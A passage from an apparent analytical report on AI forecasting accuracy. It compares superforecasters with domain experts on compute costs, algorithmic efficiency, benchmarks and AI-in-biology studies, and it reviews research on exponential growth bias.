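Cotra had made a similar mistake. Her 2020 report put the figure for 2025 at about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, even further off than the superforecasters' median. By 2022 she had raised it to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for three reasons. She had used a chip that was already being phased out, and its successor gave two to three times as much computing per dollar. She had used public rental prices, although large companies paid two to three times less. And developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed, up from a third. Using 2.5 for each of the first two corrections and 1.5 for the last gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4, almost exactly the size of her revision. She had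 warned in 2020 that she had not interviewed any hardware experts and that talking to one could easily change her mind.

The superforecasters were answering a question about retail prices, so they had no reason to allow for the discounts large companies get. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the gap between their figure and Cotra's revised one. The question also left out some savings specific to machine learning, such as those from doing arithmetic at lower precision.

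Their long-run rate is easier to defend. If prices halve every 4.1 years, computing in 2050 will be about 80 times cheaper than in 2024, whereas Cotra's 2.5 years would make it more than 1,300 times cheaper. The teams' reasons for expecting slower progress included physical limits on shrinking transistors, the risk of a war over Taiwan, and that research tends to get harder once the easy improvements are gone. One team cited a technical roadmap from the IEEE, an engineering society. These arguments are well informed, but it is too early to tell whether they are right. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, but this is weak evidence about the average rate to 2050 because it reflects one jump in three years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

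### Training efficiency on ImageNet

AlexNet is the neural network that won a 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers at OpenAI later measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. XPT participants forecast what the factor of 44 would become by 2024 and 2030.

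One team calculated that a 44-fold gain in seven years implies a gain of 44^(4/7) ≈ 8.7 over four years and 44^(10/7) ≈ 222 over ten. It multiplied each by the 44-fold gain already achieved to get 382 for 2024 and 9,768 for 2030. This correctly extrapolates an exponential trend, so the low forecasts for spending did not come from a general inability to do the arithmetic. The superforecasters' median allowed for a modest slowdown, with the compute requirement halving every 1.6 years.

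Forecasters who expected less progress pointed out that researchers now cared more about accuracy and scale than efficiency, and that nobody was submitting new results to the page where OpenAI tracked the record. Both were sensible observations about that measure. Another team found stagnation as plausible as continued exponential growth and wrote, "No one seems to know."

Cotra expected the compute requirement to halve every two to three and a half years, so the superforecasters, at 1.6 years, expected faster progress than the specialist did. But she was forecasting something broader. She started from the same OpenAI result and lengthened the halving time because she expected progress towards transformative AI to be slower than progress on a narrow task that researchers could target directly. Hadshar estimates that she lengthened it by a factor of about 1.7. The same adjustment would raise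 the superforecasters' figure to 2.7 years, in the middle of Cotra's range, and remove most of the apparent difference.

Algorithms improved faster than either Cotra or the superforecasters had forecast. An analysis that Epoch AI published in December 2022, two months after the tournament closed, found that compute requirements in computer vision had been halving every nine months. The error was larger for the most capable models. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on a comparison by John Crox, who found that algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, an improvement of 200%. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, and the superforecasters' rate comes to 54%.

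The post attributes the error to the choice of task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains on it, while much more room for improvement remained at the frontier. So Cotra had adjusted the OpenAI figure in the wrong direction. She wrote in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model.

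More recent evidence also shows no sign of stagnation. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That is the cost of running models, and its fall partly reflects cheaper chips, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast of training efficiency.

### How the errors combine

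The superforecasters expected spending to grow about 1.09-fold a year, computing per dollar 1.18-fold and algorithmic efficiency 1.54-fold. Together, these rates would roughly double effective compute each year. Crox's figures for the actual growth come to 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, effective compute would grow 32-fold if it doubled annually, compared with about 140,000-fold at Crox's rate.

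Replacing only the superforecasters' algorithmic rate with Crox's threefold figure would raise their yearly growth from 2-fold to 3.9-fold. Replacing only their spending rate with Epoch AI's 3.5-fold would raise it to 6.4-fold. Their spending forecast was therefore the larger mistake, and it also pushed back the date of transformative AI the most when Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model. Yet of the three inputs, spending depends most on company budgets, competition and investors' expectations, which good generalist forecasters should be able to judge.

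## Exponential growth bias and AI trends

Psychologists have long known that people underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, which can lead to low forecasts for reasons unrelated to machine learning. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define this exponential growth bias as the "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". If it explains the superforecasters' low numbers, the second premise of the charge is wrong about the cause, and machine learning researchers may be prone to the same error.

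Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of one hour and time horizons double every four months. After 20 months, the horizon has doubled five times and reached 32 hours. Someone who adds one hour for each four-month period expects only six hours. Their forecast of when the horizon will reach 32 hours is even further off, because adding one hour per period takes 31 periods, or more than ten years, to get there.

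The illustration is close to what happened. METR, a research group that tests AI models, put the longest time horizon at about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported horizons of up to 27 hours, though on a newer, harder set of tasks.

### A formula for the bias

Let a quantity start at κ and grow by a fraction ρ in each period, so that after t periods it is κ(1 + ρ)^t. In Stango and Zinman's model, as Schonger and Sele (2021) set it out in *Intuition and exponential growth*, a biased person behaves as if the value were

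κ(1 + ρ)^(βt), with β between 0 and 1.

Somebody with β = 1 is unbiased. Somebody with β = 0.5 answers as though each doubling takes twice as long as it does. In the illustration, β = 0.5 gives 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7 hours, which is close to the answer of the person who adds an hour per period. The formula only describes people's answers, not how they arrive at them.

Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* uses a formula in which only part of the growth compounds. At an interest rate i, a person with accuracy a thinks that one dollar becomes (1 + ai)^T + (1 − a)iT after T periods. This is the correct compound value when a = 1 and simple interest, 1 + iT, when a = 0. Levy and Tasoff chose this form over one that shrinks the exponent because shrinking the exponent makes a biased person wrong after even one period, when nothing has compounded yet, and three quarters of their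 subjects got a single period exactly right.

### Number series, savings and Covid-19

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people five numbers from a growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. In a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the 1975 result as a β of about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for those who saw graphs. These values would put the answers at about 400 and 180. (The original model also has a multiplier for a person's willingness to name large numbers, which this calculation sets to 1.)

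Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers keep citing it without checking it. That study's exact values of β therefore deserve little trust, but other researchers have found exponential growth bias with quite different methods.

Levy and Tasoff asked 569 American adults questions about savings, such as what $100 would become after 20 periods at 10% interest, and paid them for accuracy. Although the subjects had a week and could use calculators or ask friends, a third of them answered as if interest never compounded, and only 4% were fully accurate. The median accuracy was 0.53, which in Levy and Tasoff's formula corresponds to an answer of about $375 when the correct one is $673. Stango and Zinman found that households more prone to this error borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones. This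 correlation doesn't prove that the error caused the debts, but it suggests that the error isn't confined to experiments with small stakes.

In March 2020, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar showed people in 43 countries three weekly case counts from real Covid-19 outbreaks, without naming the country, and asked them to predict the next two weeks (*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, 2020). For the early phase of the outbreaks, the median prediction for the second week was 1,081 cases, while the true average was 9,189. For a later phase, the median prediction was 18,000 and the true average was 55,934. But participants who expected lockdowns to slow the disease would also have given low answers, so the experiment can't fully separate bias from a reasonable guess about what governments would do.

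Schonger and Sele removed that ambiguity by stating the growth rate, so participants had no reason to expect growth to slow. They told Swiss university students that a country had 974 infections and that the number grew by 26% a day, and asked how many people would be infected in 30 days. The answer is about a million. The median student said 15,000, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4. Another group read that infections doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median answer was 256,000, for a β of about 0.8.

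### What reduces the bias

Education does little. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between accuracy and schooling or age, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of the research, notes that the bias occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics. (Schonger and Sele left out students of mathematics and science, so their results can't add anything on this point.)

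Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it either. Of the Swiss students who saw a growth rate, 83% thought that most of the others would answer too low, yet 90% answered too low themselves. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that subjects were overconfident in their ability to answer exponential questions even when they had a spreadsheet to help them.

The evidence on explicit warnings is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate recent case numbers. A three-sentence warning partly corrected their answers. But it told them that cases were doubling every three days, which the comparison group wasn't told, so the improvement may have come from that fact rather than the rest of the warning.

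In another of their Covid experiments, everyone knew the doubling time, and half the participants estimated in five three-day steps, each exactly one doubling. These participants' final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who estimated day fifteen directly. Wagenaar and Timmers report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that estimating in steps had not helped people in the earlier work with number series. The likely reason is that those subjects had to work out the growth factor themselves, got it wrong, and applied the wrong factor at every step.

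Graphs have a poor record of correcting exponential growth bias. A chart of compound growth made no difference to Levy and Tasoff's subjects, and Banerjee and colleagues got better predictions by showing raw numbers than by showing a graph. More data can also make predictions worse. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curve, and the answers from those who saw seven were about a third as large as the answers from those who saw three. More points mean smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers, which may make the growth look gentler.

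People probably extend exponential trends more accurately on a chart with a logarithmic axis. In a study by Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth. On a logarithmic axis, each step up multiplies the value by a fixed amount, so an exponential trend becomes a straight line that a reader can simply continue.

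Restating growth as decline also helps. Timmers and Wagenaar asked 35 students to continue series that shrank exponentially. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. Many AI trends can be stated in either direction. "Algorithms become twice as efficient" and "the same result needs half the compute" describe the same progress, so a forecaster can try both.

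Forecasters, then, mainly need the doubling time and the habit of counting how many doublings fit before the deadline. They have to get the doubling time from somebody who follows AI, but the counting is school arithmetic, which a course on neural networks wouldn't teach.

### Other reasons for a low forecast

A forecaster can give a low forecast without having the bias. They may have started from old data, may have reasons to think the trend will slow, or may accept the trend but doubt that it is very useful for forecasting AGI.

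A forecaster who uses old data but the correct growth rate will be too low by a constant factor. In the illustration, a forecaster who starts from half an hour, the right figure four months ago, will predict 16 hours instead of 32 for 20 months ahead, and every other forecast will also be half of what it should be. With exponential growth bias, the error grows with the length of the forecast. The person who adds an hour per period is too low by a factor of about five after 20 months and more than 90 after 40 months. The XPT team that relied on an outdated Wikipedia article for the price of computing had a problem with its starting point, whatever else was wrong with its forecast.

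Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make a reasoned case for expecting a slowdown. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth on that curve had already begun to slow. They also built a model in which basic abilities and reasoning abilities improve at separate rates, and proved that it implies a slowdown soon. They said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

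Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* treats this paper as an amusing case of "exponential blindness", because on the day it appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that fitted the exponential trend. Later results also went against the S-curve, and in November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Ge and colleagues were wrong about the curve, but not because they failed to understand exponential growth. They knew the growth rate, wrote down an alternative and tested it against the data.

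The remaining doubt is about what the trend measures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's plot as based on 228 software engineering tasks. GPT-4's horizon on those tasks is four minutes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another example of people failing to understand exponential growth, and extrapolates a seven-month doubling to AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". Five thousand times four minutes is about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work. A forecaster could expect AI to complete half of all two-month software tasks by 2030 and still deny that this makes it 5,000 times as capable, or that it amounts to AGI. The paper acknowledges that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

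A written rationale can help to tell these cases apart:

| Cause of the low forecast | What the rationale would contain | Pattern of errors if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | A fixed amount or a small multiple on top of today's figure, and no growth rate | Grows with the length of the forecast |
| Old starting data | An outdated figure or source, followed by a sensible growth rate | The same proportion at every date |
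| Belief that the trend will bend | The current growth rate, an obstacle, and a rough date when it matters | Small at first, large after the expected bend |
| Doubt that the trend matters | Agreement about the measure, and a reason why it says little about AGI | None on the measure itself |

People can also think of a low number first and find the obstacle afterwards, so a good argument in a rationale doesn't rule out the bias. A better test would be to ask forecasters what the value would be in 2030 if the present growth rate continued. A biased forecaster will get this wrong, but somebody who expects a slowdown can answer correctly and then explain why growth won't continue at that rate. Another test would be to restate the growth rate as a doubling time, which changed the Swiss students' answers enormously but shouldn't change a reasoned sceptic's forecast.

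Compared with researchers' estimates of the trends, the growth rate behind the XPT superforecasters' $35 million forecast for compute spending implies a β of about 0.09, while their ImageNet forecast implies 0.83. A general inability to imagine exponential growth should have damaged both forecasts. But according to the rationales, one team calculated the ImageNet trend with explicit powers, while another forecast spending by applying "a modest multiplier" to current costs. The bias affects intuitive estimates, so it could easily have distorted the spending forecast and spared the ImageNet one. Some teams also gave real reasons for expecting spending to level off, and we can't tell from the published quotations how much of the error came from the bias and how much from those reasons.

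### Who is prone to it

No published experiment appears to have tested superforecasters for exponential growth bias or examined how people extend AI trends. *Anticipating AI*, a registered experiment on beliefs about technological progress, was due to run from July 2025 to September 2026. Its public entry omits the design so that participants can't learn it in advance.

Superforecasters are used to looking up data and doing the arithmetic before they commit to a number, which is the best protection available against exponential growth bias. But few of the short-range questions that earned them their reputation involve a quantity that doubles several times before the deadline, so a forecaster could have the bias and still have an excellent Brier score.

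The evidence about AI researchers is indirect. If they were strongly biased, AI milestones should keep arriving before they expect them. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions in an earlier survey of AI experts and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. That counts against a large bias but can't exclude a moderate one. A group with a 70% chance of being too late on each prediction would still do this well about one time in eight, if the twelve predictions were independent. The researchers surveyed in 2022 also expected AI to write simple Python code later than it did.

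Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of people who follow AI closely, and finds their median forecasts mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. It compares the typical respondent to a junior AI professional who expects human-level AI by 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. Exponential growth bias would produce this pattern, since revenue can keep multiplying but most benchmark scores stop at 100%. But one year is too short to be sure, and people who know AI research may simply know less about sales.

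### Extending a trend too far

The opposite error is to assume that exponential growth will continue after the conditions for it have gone. The Covid-19 outbreak, which researchers used to teach people about exponential growth, is an example. The United States had about 200,000 confirmed cases at the end of March 2020, and Lammers and colleagues had just been telling participants that the number "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". Ten more doublings would have brought the total to about 205 million by the end of April, but the actual figure was about 1.1 million. New cases had settled at roughly 30,000 a day as people stayed at home, so a straight-line forecast for April would have been more accurate than an exponential one. Lammers and colleagues counted higher estimates as better, which was a fair way to test arithmetic but not necessarily forecasting.

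AI has had a milder case. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, a rate that would have produced about 200,000-fold growth over five years. The later estimate of six months gives about 1,000-fold growth. A forecaster who trusted the 2018 rate would therefore have expected about 200 times too much growth, even though growth stayed exponential and fast.

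*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises a stronger version of this reasoning in writers such as Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. These writers start from the growth of computer hardware, treat it as an instance of exponential growth in technology as a whole, and expect that growth to continue indefinitely. Each step needs its own evidence. Schonger and Sele note that most exponential processes reach a capacity limit, and that an S-shaped model may fit better in the long run.

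The early part of an S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. A standard S-curve that levels off at L follows the formula L/(1 + 2^(−n)), where n is the number of doubling times, at the early growth rate, since the curve reached half of L. Three doubling times before that halfway point, the S-curve is only 11% below the pure exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. It is 50% below at halfway and 89% below three doubling times later. If the doubling time is four months, a trend could go from nearly indistinguishable from an exponential to almost flat within two years.

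Forecasters can't tell from past data alone where a young exponential trend will start to slow, however carefully they fit the curve. They need to know which inputs the growth depends on and how much of each is left. For AI, these include money, chips, electricity, training data and ideas for better algorithms. Machine learning researchers should have an advantage on training data and algorithms, but an economist or an engineer may know more about money, chips and electricity.

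## Who came closer on AI benchmarks

The third premise of the charge is that superforecasters forecast AI less accurately than people who know the field. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored both groups on them. Four were about AI's performance on difficult tests.

### Three benchmarks and an Olympiad

MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

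| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected too little of AI, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts on every question.

A benchmark score can take many values, so the probability of "the achieved outcome" presumably means the chance of a score at least that high. A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on this measure over many questions. The experts' 24.6% is therefore also poor, although it could be bad luck. A well-calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less on four unrelated questions about one time in 25, but 9.7% or less only about one time in a thousand.

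### How strongly the results favor the experts

The last column gives likelihood ratios. Suppose someone began with even odds on whether the experts or the superforecasters had the better picture of AI progress. The MATH result multiplies the odds in the experts' favor by 2.3, which makes it about 70% likely that they had the better picture. If the four questions were independent, the combined ratio would be 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65, and that probability would rise to 98%.

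But the questions were not independent. Someone who learned that language models had become much better at competition mathematics would have raised their forecast for the Olympiad, and probably for the exams too. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply only about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500, odds that no sensible forecaster would have stood by.

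At the other extreme, all four results could reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. The chance of all four outcomes would then equal the chance of the least likely one, which for both groups was Olympiad gold. The ratio would be 3.7, or as low as 2.2 if QuALITY is a better guide to the size of the surprise. Starting from even odds, the probability would rise to between 69% and 79%. An intermediate view is that the four results amount to two separate surprises of average size, which would give a ratio of about 8 and a probability of 89%.

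The lower half of this range is more plausible because the same few language models, trained in similar ways, produced the gains on the three benchmarks, and the Olympiad also tests mathematics. A strict calculation would compare the probability each group put close to the actual score instead of above it, which could raise or lower the ratios.

The small number of experts is another weakness. Only five to seven AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about compute. If turnout was similar on the benchmarks, one or two different answers could have changed the experts' figures substantially. Still, the experts' advantage doesn't depend entirely on the benchmarks, because they were also somewhat closer on the cost of the largest training run. Hadshar gives medians of $60 million for the experts and $35 million for the superforecasters.

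### All 38 questions

The experts' advantage disappears when all 38 questions are counted. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. By contrast, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The combined forecasts still did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters did not beat one that assumed nothing would change.

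Such algorithms do well where little changes, but AI benchmark scores changed a lot. The record on MATH rose from about 50% in July 2022 to almost 70% a year later, so a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

The experts and superforecasters were equally accurate on questions about bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons. This suggests that the experts were not better forecasters in general, so something else has to explain their lead on AI. It doesn't contradict the third premise, which is only about AI.

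One possible explanation is that experts expect a lot from the technology they study. On two climate questions, both groups were too optimistic about new technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

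### Knowledge or lucky optimism

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on all six of these technology questions. They came closer on the four where progress was fast and did worse on the two where it was slow. A forecaster who knew nothing about the subjects could have produced the same pattern by shifting the superforecasters' numbers towards faster progress.

The AI experts and climate experts were different people, so the pattern can't come from the temperament of a few individuals. It could come from selection, since people who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to make a career of it. With only two climate questions, it could also be a coincidence. The climate experts' mistakes about hydrogen also don't show that the AI experts were guessing about language models.

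There is some direct evidence that knowledge helped. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has commissioned forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2021. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compared the XPT forecasts for 2024 with results as of summer 2023. In July 2022, a language model called Minerva had raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters made most of their first-round forecasts that same month, and their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, five points above the new record.

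The AI experts did not make this mistake. Steinhardt suggests that they may have heard about Minerva in time, and that the superforecasters may have run short of time in the first round. Either way, the superforecasters lacked a published fact that anyone following the field would have known. Facts like this are easy to pass on. In a later round, one rationale cited Steinhardt's own experiment, in which forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH and the result was 50.3%, as a warning against underestimating future progress.

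The superforecasters raised their forecasts after the first round but remained below the experts. Steinhardt assessed the final forecasts before 2024 arrived by comparing them with those on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users had a year's more evidence. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the figures were 50% and 30%. All four should have been about 5% if the XPT forecasts had been well calibrated. The experts did better despite giving narrower ranges, but they too were overconfident about how high the scores could go.

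Looking at forecasters' reasons is a better way to separate knowledge from optimism. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022 and explained where he expected the improvements to come from. He expected larger models to account for most of the gains on MMLU, and they did. On MATH, he named most of the right causes but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. An optimist without technical knowledge might have guessed the scores, but probably wouldn't have got so many of the causes right. As Steinhardt admits, these are only two forecasts, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did.

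Forecasters with technical knowledge could also have caught an error in forecasts that Steinhardt had commissioned on another platform, Hypermind. The median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing systems would give 74.2%, so developers could have beaten the forecast without inventing anything. The actual result was far outside Hypermind's range.

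Inside information also affected who answered. One XPT participant commented under Steinhardt's post that they skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. If people with such knowledge had answered, their group would have looked more accurate without having better judgement.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's experiment as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress. After the first-year results in 2022, Steinhardt thought experts were even further off than the forecasters, but he based this on hallway conversations. He changed his mind when he saw experts' formal forecasts, made with a small amount of money at stake. Some of the difference may come from selection, because experts who agree to register a forecast may be more likely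 to be right.

The third premise is therefore true for the 2022 benchmark forecasts. Knowledge explains part of the experts' lead, most clearly for Minerva, but we can't tell from the published scores how much of the rest came from optimism that happened to be right.

### How a more optimistic group did in 2025

If AI experts owed their lead mainly to optimism, an even more optimistic group should have predicted too much progress at least some of the time. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI trends, surveyed such a group around the start of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter. Professional or academic experience in AI was reported by 73%, though four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90%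 expected this by 2040. Published AI researchers, asked about the same standard in 2023, gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047.

The respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
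| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the model starts with and 1 is that of human experts.)

The median forecast was clearly too high on one benchmark, too low on two and almost exactly right on two. The FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low and those made afterwards were somewhat too high, so the errors partly cancelled out.

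Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. On the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is very good calibration. But only 127 to 149 people gave a valid range on each benchmark, and they may have been more careful than the rest. With only five outcomes, a single surprise could have made many people wrong.

The respondents did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% ranges included it. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct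 starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

The respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who spend their days thinking about AI may overestimate how much other people do.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score across the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for those who expected it later. Higher is better, and scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

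This makes it harder to infer a person's accuracy on benchmarks from their AGI date, or the reverse. But the comparison is weak evidence about the superforecasters of 2022, because most of the respondents with "later" dates still expected human-level AI before 2040.

The survey had no superforecasters for comparison, and fast progress in 2025 favored optimists. But the respondents, though strongly optimistic, had little overall bias in either direction on benchmarks, which is hard to explain if people who know AI are merely enthusiastic about it.

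### AI in biology

Experts on a subject that AI is entering may not know much about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, describes a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants forecast when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, and most thought it would happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

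Neither group did well here. The biologists knew what the test measured but had no special knowledge of how fast language models were improving, so they may have been in much the same position as the superforecasters. Their mistake mattered because the median expert believed this ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

Forecasts of the results of a laboratory experiment erred in the other direction. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to also use several language models from the summer of 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with forecasts by 30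 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Completed all three tasks, internet only | Completed all three tasks, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. All three groups expected the models to help more than they did. Parry and colleagues ranked the forecasters on 12 questions from the study, and the top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

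But the virologists' main error was greatly overestimating how many novices would succeed without a language model, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard these procedures are for beginners. Their median forecasts with and without a model were 10 percentage points apart and the superforecasters' were 8 points apart, so the two groups expected a similar increase from AI. Proportionally, the superforecasters expected a larger increase, since they thought AI would double the success rate and the virologists thought AI would raise it by a third.

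The samples were also small. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the two expert groups combined, though the ranking stayed the same in more than three quarters of their resampling checks. The experiment's percentages amount to about five successes without language models and four with them. A trial this small can't rule out a modest benefit from the models, although four successes is well below the twelve or so that the superforecasters' 16% implies.

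Forecasters in the two biology studies underestimated how soon a model would do well on a written test, but overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. This counts against a simple rule that forecasters always underestimate AI. Superforecasters had no advantage on the written test, where the main uncertainty was how fast AI would improve. They did better on the laboratory experiment, which also required judging realistically what untrained people can achieve in eight weeks.

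### Where superforecasters expected faster progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored several groups' predictions against 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had been closer but had also underestimated it. Todd was not a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also marked down his own forecasts for being too slow.

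The gap between the groups has been shrinking, which will make future scores harder to interpret. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey whose experts include highly cited AI scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's 339 experts mostly agreed with its superforecasters and tended to expect slightly more progress where they differed. Computer scientists' forecasts also differed little from those of economists and policy specialists. If technical training had a large effect on forecasts, these differences should have been clearer.

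Both groups may still underestimate how fast AI will improve. In a LEAP survey that closed on May 11, 2026, experts and superforecasters both gave a median forecast of about 3.5 hours for the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that a model would reach by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR had already reported a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8.

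On at least one question, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In LEAP's fifth survey, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that human standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The question remained open because AI had not clearly beaten the superforecasters, but their earlier date looked like the better forecast.

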